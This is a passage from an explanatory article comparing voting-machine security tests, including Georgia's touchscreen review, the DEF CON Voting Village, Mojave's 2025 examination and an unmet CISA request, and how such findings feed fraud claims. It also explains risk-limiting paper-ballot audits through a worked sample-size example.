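The table compares four tests, including the one that never happened, on features that help outsiders decide whether to believe a result.

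| | Georgia's touchscreens, 2021 | Voting Village | Mojave, 2025 | Request to CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the testers worked for | People suing the state | Nobody, or themselves | Intelligence officials | Political appointees |
| Who learned the results | The public, after two years | The public, often the same day | ODNI, then the public in outline a year later | The White House only |
| Could the maker act on them? | Yes. Dominion wrote patches | Yes, from the published reports | Partly. Liberty Vote says it has no copy | No |
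| What limit did the testers state? | No evidence of a real attack | Usually clear in the technical text, less so in the summaries | No evidence of a real attack, and only one system examined | None, as there was no test |

A tester's independence depends less on who pays than on what happens if the tester reports unwelcome findings. Halderman and Springall worked for one side of a lawsuit, but a court controlled their access, CISA issued its own advisory, and the maker accepted the problem and wrote patches. Mojave's client could end the work at any time, but the result is still fairly believable because it disappointed some powerful people and Mojave had little to gain by disappointing them. Outsiders would have had much more reason for doubt if Mojave had announced that it had found the Venezuelan code.

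Publication lets other experts check a result, and Mojave's case is weaker because the report hasn't been released, through no fault of Mojave's. Wareham said he had been asking for its release for about a year. Until it appears, people have to rely on a conference talk and on what officials choose to reveal. ODNI said publicly in February 2026 that the system was "highly vulnerable to exploits" but gave few details. That is probably the worst combination for trust, because it alarms voters without telling them which machines to worry about or what anyone is doing to fix them.

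By notifying the manufacturer, testers show that they want the flaw fixed, though they can't guarantee that it will be. They can also explain what a test didn't settle by stating its limits, but those limits are what politicians and headline writers most easily leave out.

### How findings turn into claims of fraud

In July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that foreign adversaries could get into voting machines and flip votes. *Fact-checking Mullin’s claim that foreign adversaries can access voting machines* (Tuquero, 2026) found that experts had long warned of vulnerabilities, but that other security measures would make a large attack difficult and that there was no evidence of any attempt in earlier elections. Mullin made such an attack sound easier than the experts' warnings had suggested.

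*Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues* (Nickel, 2026) reports that some security researchers feared Mojave's findings would serve the same purpose. Gulati said he had hesitated to work for the administration for this reason, but decided that other people's bad motives did not make the security work wrong. DEF CON has faced the problem too. Vice reported that claims about the 2020 election found a receptive audience there after failing in court.

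This is a real drawback of public testing, but cancelling the tests would probably not reduce it much. The best-known false story about Dominion, that software from another company, Smartmatic, let foreigners control its machines, did not start from a researcher's finding. Halderman called it "technically incoherent" because the two companies' products use different platforms and programming languages. Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims of this sort. People who want to believe that an election was stolen don't need a real vulnerability, but a real one makes the story more persuasive to everyone else.

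A negative result also doesn't persuade people who are already certain. Five sources told Reuters that the administration expanded its investigation to Georgia and Arizona after Mojave found no trace of hacking. Settling an argument about a past election takes evidence about the votes, because testing a machine shows only what could have happened.

### Paper ballots and audits

Philip Stark, a retired statistician from the University of California, Berkeley, who developed a method of auditing paper ballots, spoke at the Voting Village on the same afternoon as Wareham, according to the programme of DEF CON Voting Village (2026). At another recent conference he explained that "a vulnerability is not an exploit", Gibson reports, using "exploit" to mean an actual intrusion rather than a working method for one. A key under the doormat does not mean that someone has used it to open the door. Stark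 says that voting systems are "garbage" from a security point of view, but that there is no direct evidence that anyone has changed the outcome of a federal election.

Paper ballots make it possible to hold both views without simply hoping for the best. A simplified example shows how few randomly drawn ballots people may need to check in a risk-limiting audit. Suppose machines report that Ann beat Bob by 20 percentage points. Switching one vote from Bob to Ann changes the margin by two votes, so if Bob really tied or won, the machines must have misread at least 10% of the ballots. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ballots would all match the machines' records is then at most

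0.9^*n*.

If Ann actually lost, auditors who check 29 ballots have just under a 5% chance of finding no mismatch. So if they find none, either Ann won or something quite unlikely has happened. If the reported margin is 2 points, misreading only 1% of the ballots could change the result, and the auditors must check 299 for the same assurance. The number depends on the margin and hardly at all on whether 10,000 or a million people voted. Real audits usually check more, because they have to allow for an occasional innocent mismatch.

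An audit's result depends on ballots that officials have kept safe and that record what voters wanted, not on the machine's security. Gibson reports that about 23% of registered voters live in places where everyone who votes in person must use a ballot-marking device. If the device prints the wrong name and the voter misses it, even a perfect audit will confirm the wrong name.

A second review from MIT Election Lab (2023) found that researchers had done very little to test the common claim that audits make people trust elections more. Learning how few ballots an audit will check may even lower people's confidence, as it did for 105 people in the United States in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audit*. Their doubt is understandable, but 29 ballots are enough in the example above because the race was not close. Officials who announce the number should probably explain why it is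 enough.

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, surveyed 2,000 Americans in early 2023 about their confidence in elections after different hypothetical audits. The audit's procedure, including who conducted it, affected confidence much more than its findings did, unless it found exceptionally large errors. This is encouraging for officials who find a few mismatches and want to report them honestly. It also means that an audit could win trust by looking respectable, even if its statistics were unsound.

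Audits appeal to people with very different suspicions. In November 2024, computer scientists urged Vice President Kamala Harris to seek recounts in key states because allies of Trump had gained access to voting software after the 2020 election, according to *Computer Scientists* (Erikson, 2024). Activists who doubted the 2020 result persuaded Lycoming County, Pennsylvania, to count more than 59,000 ballots by hand, and the results did not differ significantly from the machines' totals. One of those activists later joined the Department of Homeland Security and drafted a letter threatening to withhold security grants from states that did not audit paper ballots, according to Democracy Docket's *Another election denial leader, hired by DHS, drafted letter threatening states*. Auditing paper ballots is good practice, and 36 states already did it, but withholding security money from the others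 would be unlikely to make their elections safer.

Voting machines failed in New York State on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms, and people on the right made unfounded accusations of fraud, according to Ensegundos.do's *Fallo en máquinas electorales de estado de Nueva York* (2026). Local officials said they would count every ballot. They could keep that promise without the machines because New York votes on paper. In 2006, officials in Sarasota County had no paper to examine and could not have made the same promise.
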